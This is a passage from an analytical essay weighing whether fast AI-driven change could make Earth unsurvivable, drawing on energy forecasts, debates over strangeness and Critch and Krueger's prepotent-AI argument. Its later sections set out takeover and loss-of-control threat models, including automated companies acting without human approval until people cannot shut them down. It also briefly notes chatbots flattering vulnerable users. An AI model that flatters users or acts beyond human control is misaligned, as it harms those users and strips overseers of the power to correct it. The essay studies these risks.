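AI's own growth depends on some slow physical steps. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies the world's energy supply, projected in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, twice the current amount (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The IEA also warned that rapid expansion is straining power grids and disrupting the supply of equipment.

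Companies want to build far more data centres than some grids can power. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. That is roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news report on the outlook, says that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than current peak demand if companies built them all.

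Projects can wait a long time to connect to the grid. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind farms, solar plants, batteries and data centres, are in queues around the world, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. But the agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term, so a good part of the delay comes from how people run the grid.

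Developers in the United States also plan to get around the queues by burning natural gas at the data centres, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from earlier in 2026. About a fifth of those projects had started clearing land or building. To make the supply reliable, developers have to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than they need, and gas turbines are in short supply. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips use will probably last at least until the end of 2027. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the number of proposed projects is straining planning systems and delaying approvals.

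These limits restrict thinking less than they restrict buildings. The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If that continued for five years, three times the electricity could run 300,000 times as many tasks of the same kind. However, people are moving to more demanding tasks, and an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. If each task used a thousand times more energy, the number of tasks could still grow 300-fold.

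Electricity supply could still grow too slowly for the forecasts that assume ever more chips. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of 2.5 times a year, the computing power used to run AI would grow almost 100-fold in five years. If the electricity supply tripled in that time, the amount of computing chips do per unit of energy would have to about double every year, which is faster than it has usually improved. If chips didn't improve that fast, better software would have to make up the difference.

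### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate invention, the application of an invention in useful products, and the adoption of those products across society. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an application, and adoption happens when many law firms use the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most advances in generative AI so far are inventions and a few are applications.

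Each stage moves at its own pace. A lab may release a new model every few months, while a hospital that wants to use one has to test it, train staff, change its records system and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the work around the motors, which took decades.

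In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they stress that slow change can still be unpredictable. The social effects of a technology depend on how people use it, so nobody can work them out from the technology alone. AI companions, and the harm that chatbots do by flattering vulnerable users, surprised most observers. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections on a large scale, but the guide counts this among the predicted risks that had not materialised. Chatbots became companions and harmed vulnerable users well before most institutions had reorganised around them, so even slow adoption can bring some strange results.

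*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a part-by-part reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that their account of how people and machines will divide the work doesn't apply to "superintelligent" AI, which they consider incoherent as usually described. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their working time supervising AI. Their account leaves out the case that matters most here, in which AI systems could do the testing, training and redesign themselves. The slowness of human organisations would then be a weaker guide to how fast AI spreads.

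Adoption also matters less when the inventor is the main user. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training finishes, without persuading a hospital or law firm to buy anything. So the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with slow change almost everywhere else. For the wider world to change as fast, people outside the company still have to put the results to use.

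### What the economy shows

Long-run economic growth is the best evidence for the view that change will be slow. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as observing that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over that time, the US economy has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, so growth has not sped up with computing power. This is weaker evidence about AI, because older computers needed a person to decide what to do with each result and AI agents increasingly don't.

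Productivity in 2025 and 2026 doesn't show whether an explosion is coming. The IEA found initial signs that AI is raising productivity in some sectors, but both views predict this for an early stage. The agency also expects extra growth from AI to raise the world's energy demand by only 1 to 4 percent in 2035, partly because the growth is concentrated in services that use little energy.

Adoption fits the fast view better. According to the IEA, major AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold in a year. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two-thirds, which suggests that people and companies are using AI more heavily as well as trying it. But nobody has comprehensive figures on how often or how deeply people use AI, and a company that pays for thousands of accounts may have changed little about how it works.

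The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected that spending to rise another 75 percent in 2026. Five companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production. This supports the view that AI is already changing the physical economy, but the spending reflects what companies expect and doesn't show that the investment will pay off.

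The clearest evidence of rapid change in AI's abilities comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. People compare the agent's work on each project with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

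When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent at high effort, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21 percent.

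A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months supports the fast view of what AI can do, and the test is harder to dismiss than most because it uses work that clients paid for. The rise shows less about how much the economy has changed. Suppose a business had many equally long projects like these and AI finished 41.3 percent of them instantly. The business would get through all its work 1.7 times as fast as without AI, compared with 1.03 times at the original score and 10 times at 90 percent. If scores keep rising, the effect on output could therefore stay modest for a while and then grow very quickly, so slow growth today is weaker evidence than it seems against rapid change later.

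### Fast software and slow concrete

The evidence suggests that acceleration is uneven. Change is already much faster than before in work that computers can check and that requires no physical steps. Progress that depends on long trials, new power lines or the consent of many people may speed up by a factor of two or ten, or hardly at all. Premise 2 could therefore hold in some fields long before it holds for the world as a whole.

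This doesn't necessarily make people safer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. An economy needs nearly all its links to improve before it grows much faster, whereas damage to a single link can do great harm. Jones's examples involve misuse, with hackers using AI to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, but the reasoning also covers accidents. A faulty update that thousands of companies install overnight could stop payments or deliveries, and people may need weeks to repair the damage.

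The conditions that keep people alive, such as temperature, air and food supply, mostly change through mining, building, farming and burning fuel, which are the activities with the most slow steps. To move these conditions quickly toward dangerous levels, machines would have to speed up heavy industry as well as thought. The queues for turbines and grid connections suggest that this industrial speedup has barely begun.

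## What makes a future strange, and whether strangeness is a harm

Premise 2 also holds that the world becomes stranger as machines do more of its thinking. A future can be strange in three ways that people often confuse. It can be unfamiliar, meaning nobody has lived through anything like it; incomprehensible, meaning people can't work out how it operates or why things happen in it; or unwelcome, meaning it conflicts with what people value now.

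A future could be strange because it is unfamiliar, hard to understand or unwelcome, and each of these can occur without the others. Lightning was familiar, but nobody could explain it until the eighteenth century. The Moon landing in 1969 was unfamiliar, but the engineers knew how they had done it and most people watching were delighted. War is familiar and fairly easy to understand, but hardly anyone wants one. So a prediction that the future will be "strange" is vague unless the person making it says which kind they mean.

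### A peasant in London

Suppose somebody brought a peasant from the England of 1300 to present-day London. Almost everything would be unfamiliar, including the size of the city, which has more people than all of England had then. The peasant would soon learn to use taps, buses and a phone, though, like most Londoners, without knowing how the phone works. Some of the city would be very unwelcome, such as the banking districts, because the medieval Church taught that charging interest was a sin.

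The peasant would also probably live longer in London than at home, because London is fairly safe despite being strange. Perhaps half the children in a medieval village died before they grew up, mostly from infections and hunger that everyone there knew well.

The peasant example is less reassuring than it looks. The peasant arrives in London, where about nine million people already know how to live, and some of them can offer a bed and vaccinations and explain the traffic lights. If AI changed the whole world that much within a few years, everyone would be a newcomer at once. AI systems might make good guides, but people would then depend on them for basic safety. People also built London for human bodies, and a place that machines design around factories and data centres might not suit them. The example also uses a future in which we already know humans survived.

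### Vinge's wall and Toffler's shock

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, gives the classic argument that the future will be incomprehensible. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could imagine results much faster than humans would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Vinge called this point, where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", the singularity, and expected it between 2005 and 2030.

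Vinge thought science-fiction writers felt the effect first. They once set their unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead, but by the 1980s their most careful extrapolations put the unknowable in the near future. Vinge called this "an opaque wall across the future".

How much of the future people could understand depends on what kind of mind shapes it. Vinge distinguished a mind that works like a human one, only faster, from a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would reach any human insight. Given enough time, people could follow a faster mind's work, but they might never follow the work of a mind as far above them as they are above dogs. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem may have been mostly the fast kind, since they could build on published methods.

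Even then, people could predict some things. Anyone who could foresee all of a chess champion's moves could play as well as the champion, but a weak player can still predict that the champion will win. Physics also limits what machines can do. For example, any machine that uses energy gives off heat. Vinge predicted, among other things, that automation would replace increasingly high-level jobs as the singularity approached, and that competition would make any law against building such machines ineffective.

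Vinge called "the physical extinction of the human race" one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest, given the many ways people treat animals. Vinge did not infer that humans would die, which seems right. If every model of the future fails, the models that predict death fail along with the reassuring ones, including the historical-norm argument that people will manage because they have managed before. Not knowing what will happen is a good reason to take precautions, but it can't support a confident forecast of extinction. Adding Critch and Krueger's claim that most possible worlds would kill humans would suggest that an unknown one probably would too, but the danger would then come from that claim, and the strangeness would add nothing to it.

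An older worry is about how fast the world changes. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a 1950s conversation with the computing pioneer John von Neumann. They discussed accelerating technology and a coming point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected such progress to bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

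The writer Alvin Toffler thought that failing to absorb change was itself the danger. He named his 1970 bestseller *Future Shock* after culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a foreign country, and applied the idea to people who undergo "too much change in too short a time". Unlike travellers, people with future shock can't go home, because the society they knew has gone. He expected the effects to include anxiety, apathy and physical illness.

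On this view, how strange something is depends on how long people have had to get used to it. A smartphone would bewilder someone waking from a fifty-year sleep but is ordinary to a ten-year-old. Toffler's idea is therefore close to a rate threshold, and it is easier to test than Vinge's. Since 1970 people have absorbed personal computers, the internet and smartphones. Many have complained of stress, but average life expectancy worldwide has risen by more than 15 years. This is strong evidence that change at the pace of those decades isn't deadly, but much weaker evidence that change fifty times as fast wouldn't be.

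### Proofs that nobody has read

Mathematics is the clearest current example of machine thinking going beyond human understanding. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked it.

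No human has read the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, as the mathematician Christina Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* The proof almost certainly contains a new link between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where. Pagel adds that people can't make sense of most of the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released this year.

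According to Leo Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the proof's ideas. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, had a 164-page guide for human readers ready the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that. The guide, written with the help of three AI systems, is a rough draft that still rests on thirteen statements it doesn't fully prove. But it suggests that the proof is very long and difficult for humans rather than beyond their understanding.

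AI is helping people read as well as write. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human without AI. One expert had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after it was posted, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

A readable explanation can also mislead. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof published with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The computer check therefore doesn't show that the written argument is correct, and a person who studied only the written version could wrongly believe they understood what the computer had checked.

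The organisers of STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, have decided that a lack of understanding is a harm worth some effort to prevent. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers feared a flood of mediocre papers and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. For the 2027 conference, they limited each author to five submissions and made the submissions and their authors' names public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

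The most unusual rule requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing, but a human author has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The program committee had expected perhaps 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. STOC received 1,665, according to the public list.

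The rules protect understanding by tying publication to something only a person can do, at a person's speed. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) describes the same limit from experience. AI can often do in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours, yet it makes dynomight only about 50 percent more productive, partly because it is still bad at some steps. And as long as doing mathematics includes understanding it, a person can do it only so fast, however good AI becomes. But dynomight thinks people could go a lot faster than they do now without giving up understanding.

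Mathematicians have good reason to mind if nobody understands a proof. David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." If that is right, such a proof leaves out most of what mathematicians were working for, though it doesn't endanger anyone's life.

Incomprehension would be dangerous in cases where the results are harder to check than the Riemann proof. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still debate exactly how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Patients survive because an anaesthetist can watch their breathing and pulse and adjust the dose. In mathematics, Lean can similarly check a proof that no one understands. A redesigned food system has no such check. If machines ran one that no person understood, people might learn of a fault only when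 deliveries stopped, and some would die because no one knew how to repair it in time.

### Forums full of machines

Some online spaces now have more machines than people in them. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026, was meant for AI agents to post on while humans watched. Such a forum is unfamiliar because until recently nearly every conversation was between people. It is also hard to understand, even though anyone can read the posts. Readers can't easily tell whether an agent came up with a post or its owner told it what to write. When thousands of agents reply to one another, it may be impossible to say why one idea spread and another didn't.

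Many people would dislike such a place if it replaced somewhere they used to meet friends. But they could leave it, or set up a forum that admits only people. STOC has done something similar on a small scale by requiring in its call for papers that every listed author be human.

Leaving is harder when people depend on what happens in the space. Suppose AI agents did most of the world's grain trading, and prices began to move for reasons no human could follow. A bakery would still have to buy flour. These agents might be no stranger than the ones on Moltbook, but their mistakes could leave people hungry.

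### Hanson's unaligned descendants

Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that unwelcome change will come with or without AI, because people's descendants will hold very different values. He assumes that culture will keep pace with technology and the economy, as he thinks it roughly has for 100,000 years, and that culture can raise humans to hold almost any values. If change came fifty times faster than it does today, an 80-year life would contain as much of it as 4,000 years do at today's pace. Old people would share the world with much younger people who had more power and disagreed with them about nearly everything. In AI safety terms, the descendants would be "unaligned" with their ancestors.

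Hanson then compares this with the scenario that frightens many people, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, changes its values and kills everyone. The main differences are that in the AI scenario the descendants come from machinery instead of biology, the change happens faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. Hanson questions whether coming from machinery can matter so much and finds the assumed speed implausible. In the slower scenario, older people might at least retire and live off their investments, though Hanson admits this is far from certain if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would now.

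Hanson worries that people will stop progress once they can see where it leads. He thinks the public effectively voted against nuclear energy fifty years ago because people could picture that future so vividly. Language models now give people another vivid picture of the future.

Joe Carlsmith replied in an essay series on otherness and control, which also responds to Hanson's broader charge that people worried about AI treat it as a hated outsider. Carlsmith agrees that people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for dangerous ones, but thinks some differences warrant fear. If Bob is different because he likes to murder people, it is reasonable, not prejudiced, to keep him away from power.

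A lot depends on what AI systems will be like. Hanson expects them to resemble people, because companies will design them to fill human roles and because laws and social incentives will constrain them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue for this enough. An AI system that works well in a human job doesn't necessarily have human-like values. And laws protect people partly because humans have the power to enforce them, and humans may lose that power if AI systems come to have most of the physical power.

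Carlsmith is more interested in the claim that future humans will differ from people today. If human values would drift so far that the resulting world was worthless by present standards, anyone who cares about the future has reason to be more careful about how values change. It would be odd to conclude that AI values matter less because human values might go wrong too.

Hanson's side could answer that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force Greek values on them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad that their own values came about. If people filled the future with beings who wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve after careful reflection. Perhaps somebody could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong, and then Aristotle would have been glad that later people abolished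 it. But Hanson can't easily rely on this test, because on Hanson's account reason had little to do with how values changed. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about trying to control what future people value, and thinks others should too.

Carlsmith's argument about fear is stronger than Hanson's. Hanson plausibly explains why many people dislike the prospect of advanced AI, but people who dislike change can still be right about a danger. One of Hanson's readers also commented that many people who fear AI generally welcome new technology.

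The other reader's objection, that extinction is an important extra detail, also limits how far Hanson's argument can support or undermine the argument about strangeness. Hanson's assumptions support premise 2, since they predict fast and very unwelcome change. But they are about our descendants, so they describe a future in which humans or something like them survived. Carlsmith also separates the two issues, treating the drift of human values as a problem about whether the future is good, not about whether everyone dies. Medieval peasants, present-day Londoners and the descendants Hanson describes would disagree about religion, money and family, but nearly all of them would object to extinction.

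A change of values could end the species without killing anybody if people stopped wanting children. Suppose women everywhere had 1.4 children on average, about two-thirds of the number needed to keep a population steady. A population of eight billion would then fall to a thousand in about 39 generations, or well over a thousand years. That leaves a lot of time for people to change their minds, and any group that kept having large families would grow. Extremely fast cultural change might shorten the process, but it could just as easily reverse it.

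### What Grace expects to lose

Katja Grace wrote about the unwelcome future more personally in a 2023 essay, *The other side of the tidal wave*. Grace put the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10 to 20 percent, but felt more distressed than that risk alone would explain. Even if humans survive, Grace found it hard to imagine life not going "kind of off the rails". The things at risk included writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, and friendships in which people can be useful to one another. Grace didn't trust that whatever replaced them would be good, or that people could undo the change.

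Many readers replied that people adapt. A keen chess player said that chess had become more enjoyable now that a smartphone can beat the world champion, because players can learn afterwards what they should have played. Others noted that most people have never been the best at anything and still enjoy what they do. One reader suspected Grace of status quo bias, arguing that the essay would read much the same with "industrial revolution" in place of "AI", and that most people would rather live today than in the Middle Ages.

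The chess example is good evidence about activities people enjoy for their own sake, but weaker evidence about being needed. Nobody relied on an amateur's chess games, but people do rely on doctors, teachers and friends who give good advice, and being relied on is part of what makes those roles satisfying. One reader who shared Grace's distress said being useful was essential to enjoying life. Another reader answered the comparison with industrialisation by saying that earlier machines replaced muscles but left the brain in charge.

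Mathematicians are already going through something like what Grace described. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI start-up, told about 150 students, postdocs and professors that some of them might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. The audience responded with anger and frustration. Around the same time, Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". These reactions came within days of the announcement, so they can't show whether mathematicians will adapt, but they show that the loss feels real to people whose lives are in no danger.

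The most useful reply to Grace on the question of survival came from a reader who asked what happens to people who fail to adapt. Someone who never learns to enjoy the latest social media app only misses some fun, the reader said, but peasants during industrialisation who expected their work would always be necessary lost their fields to a factory and starved because they couldn't get a job there. The peasants' food depended on adapting in time. The same reader was content to find a hobby in a world of capable robots, as long as somebody had solved the problem of how people without valuable work get food and healthcare. The reader thought it was a separate question whether people would survive until then.

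The losses Grace describes would be serious, and someone could reasonably oppose fast AI development because of them alone. They might even count as an existential catastrophe in the broad sense if they were permanent and drastic enough. But they don't bring humanity closer to a survivability threshold, because people can stay alive without useful skills or anything left to discover.

### How strangeness could contribute to extinction

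Strangeness can still make deaths more likely indirectly. People's habits and safety rules may not fit unfamiliar conditions. When people can't understand the systems they rely on, they notice faults late and repair them slowly. And if the people in charge come to hold different enough values, they may stop caring whether everyone else has what they need. Each of these worsens the effects of a hazard, such as a failed harvest or a new disease, but doesn't cause deaths without one.

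A very strange world can still keep people alive if they still have the power to protect the few conditions they need to survive. People defend these conditions much harder than others. They will put up with new music, new jobs and new laws, but they will go to great lengths to keep clean water and enough food. If changes happened at random, a world that had changed in nearly every respect would probably have changed in some that matter for survival, but people's efforts to protect those conditions make such changes less likely.

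The International Space Station is an extreme example, unlike anywhere humans evolved. Its crew float and see about 16 sunrises a day. Crews have still lived there since 2000, because engineers keep the temperature comfortable and the air pressure close to that at sea level. They also depend on cargo ships from Earth and on people on the ground who understand the station in detail. If the supplies stopped, or nobody could understand a fault in the air system, the crew would be in danger even if they were used to life in orbit.

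## The physical conditions people need to survive

Premise 3 is hard to dispute in its level form, so the disagreement is over how easily a world full of machine thinking would lose the conditions people need, such as breathable air. The fullest argument that it would lose them easily is in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

### Transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI

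Critch and Krueger classify AI by what it does to the Earth, whatever its intelligence or goals. They use three categories, each a subset of the one before:

- Transformative AI changes the world roughly as much as farming or industry did.
- Prepotent AI changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone alive agreed to try.
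- Unsurvivable AI brings about conditions in which the human species can't survive. The paper usually calls this "misaligned prepotent AI".

Critch gave examples in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). An AI that sold very cheap solar panels door to door might end the need for fossil fuels and upset relations between countries. This AI would be transformative, but people could stop it by not answering the door. An AI that looked after everyone's health and education, and that nobody could switch off, would be prepotent, yet people might live under it forever.

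The argument doesn't require a takeover, because the definition of an AI system covers any collection of automated decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate. The separate systems of thousands of companies could together be prepotent. They wouldn't need weapons to be unstoppable, because people might depend on them too heavily to give them up. Critch thinks people could probably give up electricity if they all decided to, but with great difficulty. If they depended even more heavily on a future technology, they might be unable to give it up.

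AI could also become prepotent without being generally more intelligent than people. It might only need to be better at engineering, or very good at persuading governments to hand over resources, or able to copy itself too fast for anyone to intervene, much as a virus can kill a large animal by multiplying.

The paper mostly sets aside the possibility that people could prevent their extinction at every step but never do. This possibility matters for the argument about strangeness because competition could bring it about, since every company might be able to stop but wait for the others to stop first.

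### The Human Fragility Argument

People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and moderate temperature, pressure and radiation. They also need to avoid many poisons. Critch said in the interview that increasing the amount of almost any chemical element on Earth would kill humans. Machines already work on the seabed, in space and on Mars, where people could survive only with machines to protect them.

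Some machines, such as Mars rovers, can work where humans couldn't survive unprotected, but most machine thinking happens in data centres, which need steady power and a lot of cooling. The factories that make their chips need extremely pure water. AI companies therefore have commercial reasons to avoid some kinds of damage to the planet. Those reasons don't extend to protecting farmland, because machines don't need food.

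The Human Fragility Argument runs as follows:

1. "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity."
2. So if people deploy a prepotent AI system without any effort to make it safe, it will probably bring about one of those states.
3. More effort, of better quality and better coordinated, would reduce the risk.
4. Without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe, it is hard to tell how dangerous a particular system is, or how much of the danger more effort would remove.

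Critch and Krueger don't claim that prepotent AI would kill everyone no matter what people did, and they say their paper doesn't address how much care would be enough.

### Twenty conditions

Critch and Krueger accept that any particular way for Earth to become unsurvivable is unlikely. But they think it is much more likely that at least one of them will happen, because people need so many conditions to hold at once.

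Suppose people need 20 conditions to survive, and AI-driven change has a 5 percent chance of violating each one. If the violations are independent, the chance that all 20 conditions hold is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one fails is about 64 percent. But if the same events would violate all 20, the chance that at least one fails is only 5 percent.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because many failures would have a common cause. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments lose all control over industry. If they do, each condition has a 50 percent chance of failing, and if they don't, none fails. Each condition still has a 5 percent chance of failing overall, but the chance that at least one fails is now about 10 percent, almost exactly the chance that governments lose control. Adding another hundred conditions would barely raise that chance.

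Some failures also exclude each other, which raises the total chance that at least one condition fails. For example, the Earth can't be too hot and too cold at once. If no two conditions could fail together, the total would be 100 percent. The 5 percent figure is only an illustration. If each condition had an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing, the total would be about 2 percent.

A reader made a similar argument in the comments on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). The reader listed several conditions that human life needs, including the right surface temperature, air that isn't toxic and a strong enough magnetic field around the Earth. The reader thought people would probably die if an AI that didn't share human values took on extremely large projects that affected many of these conditions. That seems right, but the argument depends mostly on the assumption that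 the projects would affect many of them. Very large industries can leave most of these conditions unchanged. For example, data centres wouldn't weaken the Earth's magnetic field, however many were built.

### An arbitrarily generated planet

The weakest step in the Human Fragility Argument is the move from "most states are deadly" to "a deadly state is likely". Critch and Krueger support this step by comparing an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet. They expect both to be unsurvivable.

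Most planets would kill people quickly, because their temperature and air result from physical processes unrelated to what people need. AI-driven change, by contrast, starts on a planet that already suits people, and the people who build AI, pay for it and decide how to use it need the same air and food as everyone else. Similarly, most possible settings of an airliner's controls would crash it, but nearly every flight lands safely because pilots choose the settings and want to survive.

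The number of deadly states is therefore weak evidence of how likely they are. Critch and Krueger partly recognise this when they write that the danger depends on the distribution the AI comes from, which depends on how much effort people put into safety. Their argument is strongest for a system that people deploy with no such effort, and people are unlikely to do that deliberately.

Still, people can damage things they need. The chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, did not know that they would harm the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Scientists discovered the problem in 1973, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to ban CFCs. Critch and Krueger cite the treaty as a reason for optimism, and it does show people protecting a condition they all needed. But the treaty came 14 years after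 the discovery, and it worked because people were able to stop making CFCs, which they could not do with a prepotent technology.

Competition can also lead people to damage things they need. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which companies let software take over their management because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and sell people cheap goods. Countries with loose rules boom, so others loosen theirs. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, they depend on them too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't, gradually run out.

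It is hard to see why the shareholders would let this happen, since software that did what they wanted would presumably warn them long before the water ran out. Perhaps boards set their software to act without approval because companies that waited were losing business. Every board might want all companies to slow down, but any company that did so alone would lose business. This plausibly explains how the damage starts. It explains less convincingly how the damage continues until everyone is dead, because even the most successful owner would then lose everything, and governments have banned profitable products for much smaller harms.

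Critch gives another answer in a later essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. Critch still expects industries to automate until the economy can run without people, and expects people to die from pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. Critch also predicts that a significant and increasingly powerful group of people will be okay with human extinction. That would explain why nobody stops the process, but the argument would then depend on powerful people accepting extinction as well as on how much the world changes.

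### How much care would be enough

Research on dangerous industries gives conflicting evidence. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that people should expect serious accidents. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Critch and Krueger argue that if AI turned the whole world into such a system, catastrophic failures would be the default. But researchers who study "highly reliable organizations" have found that well-managed hazardous operations can run for decades without an accident.

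Tight coupling can make financial markets crash quickly. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs belonging to competing firms helped cause a "flash crash", in which US share prices plunged within minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss by the end of the day, partly because an exchange's computers automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The crash supports Perrow's worry about speed, but it also shows that a simple way to stop a system can help a lot.

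The record of reliable organisations is encouraging but too short to be conclusive. An operation with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has a 74 percent chance of getting through 30 years without one. Prepotent AI would have to stay safe indefinitely, and people couldn't shut it down after a near miss. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would take that risk when they could build very useful AI that people can still stop.

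In the interview, Critch compared the conditions on Earth to a set of knobs. People don't set the knobs perfectly, but as long as they control them, they can gradually correct their mistakes, as they might still do with climate change.

### Heat from a growing industry

Critch and Krueger imagine that ten years from now half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than they can today. If polluting industries sped up the most, they might destroy the environment very quickly, even though nobody meant any harm.

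Temperature is the easiest condition to put numbers on. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, even if it comes from a nuclear power station that emits no carbon dioxide. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much of this heat a planet could take. At present it is tiny, about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases that people have added. But it grows with energy use. In their model, the warming is:

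ΔT = T × [(1 + 4Q ÷ (S × (1 − A)))^¼ − 1]

Here T is the Earth's average temperature (288 kelvin, or about 15°C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (about 0.3).

Balbi and Lingam consider three levels of warming. A rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. A rise of 12°C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. At about 42°C, the planet could lose much of its liquid water. The formula gives the following results for energy use that grows steadily from today's level:

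| Warming from waste heat | Energy use compared with today | Time at 1% growth a year | Time at 30% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | about 500 times | 630 years | 24 years |
| 12°C | about 1,100 times | 700 years | 27 years |
| 42°C | about 4,300 times | 840 years | 32 years |

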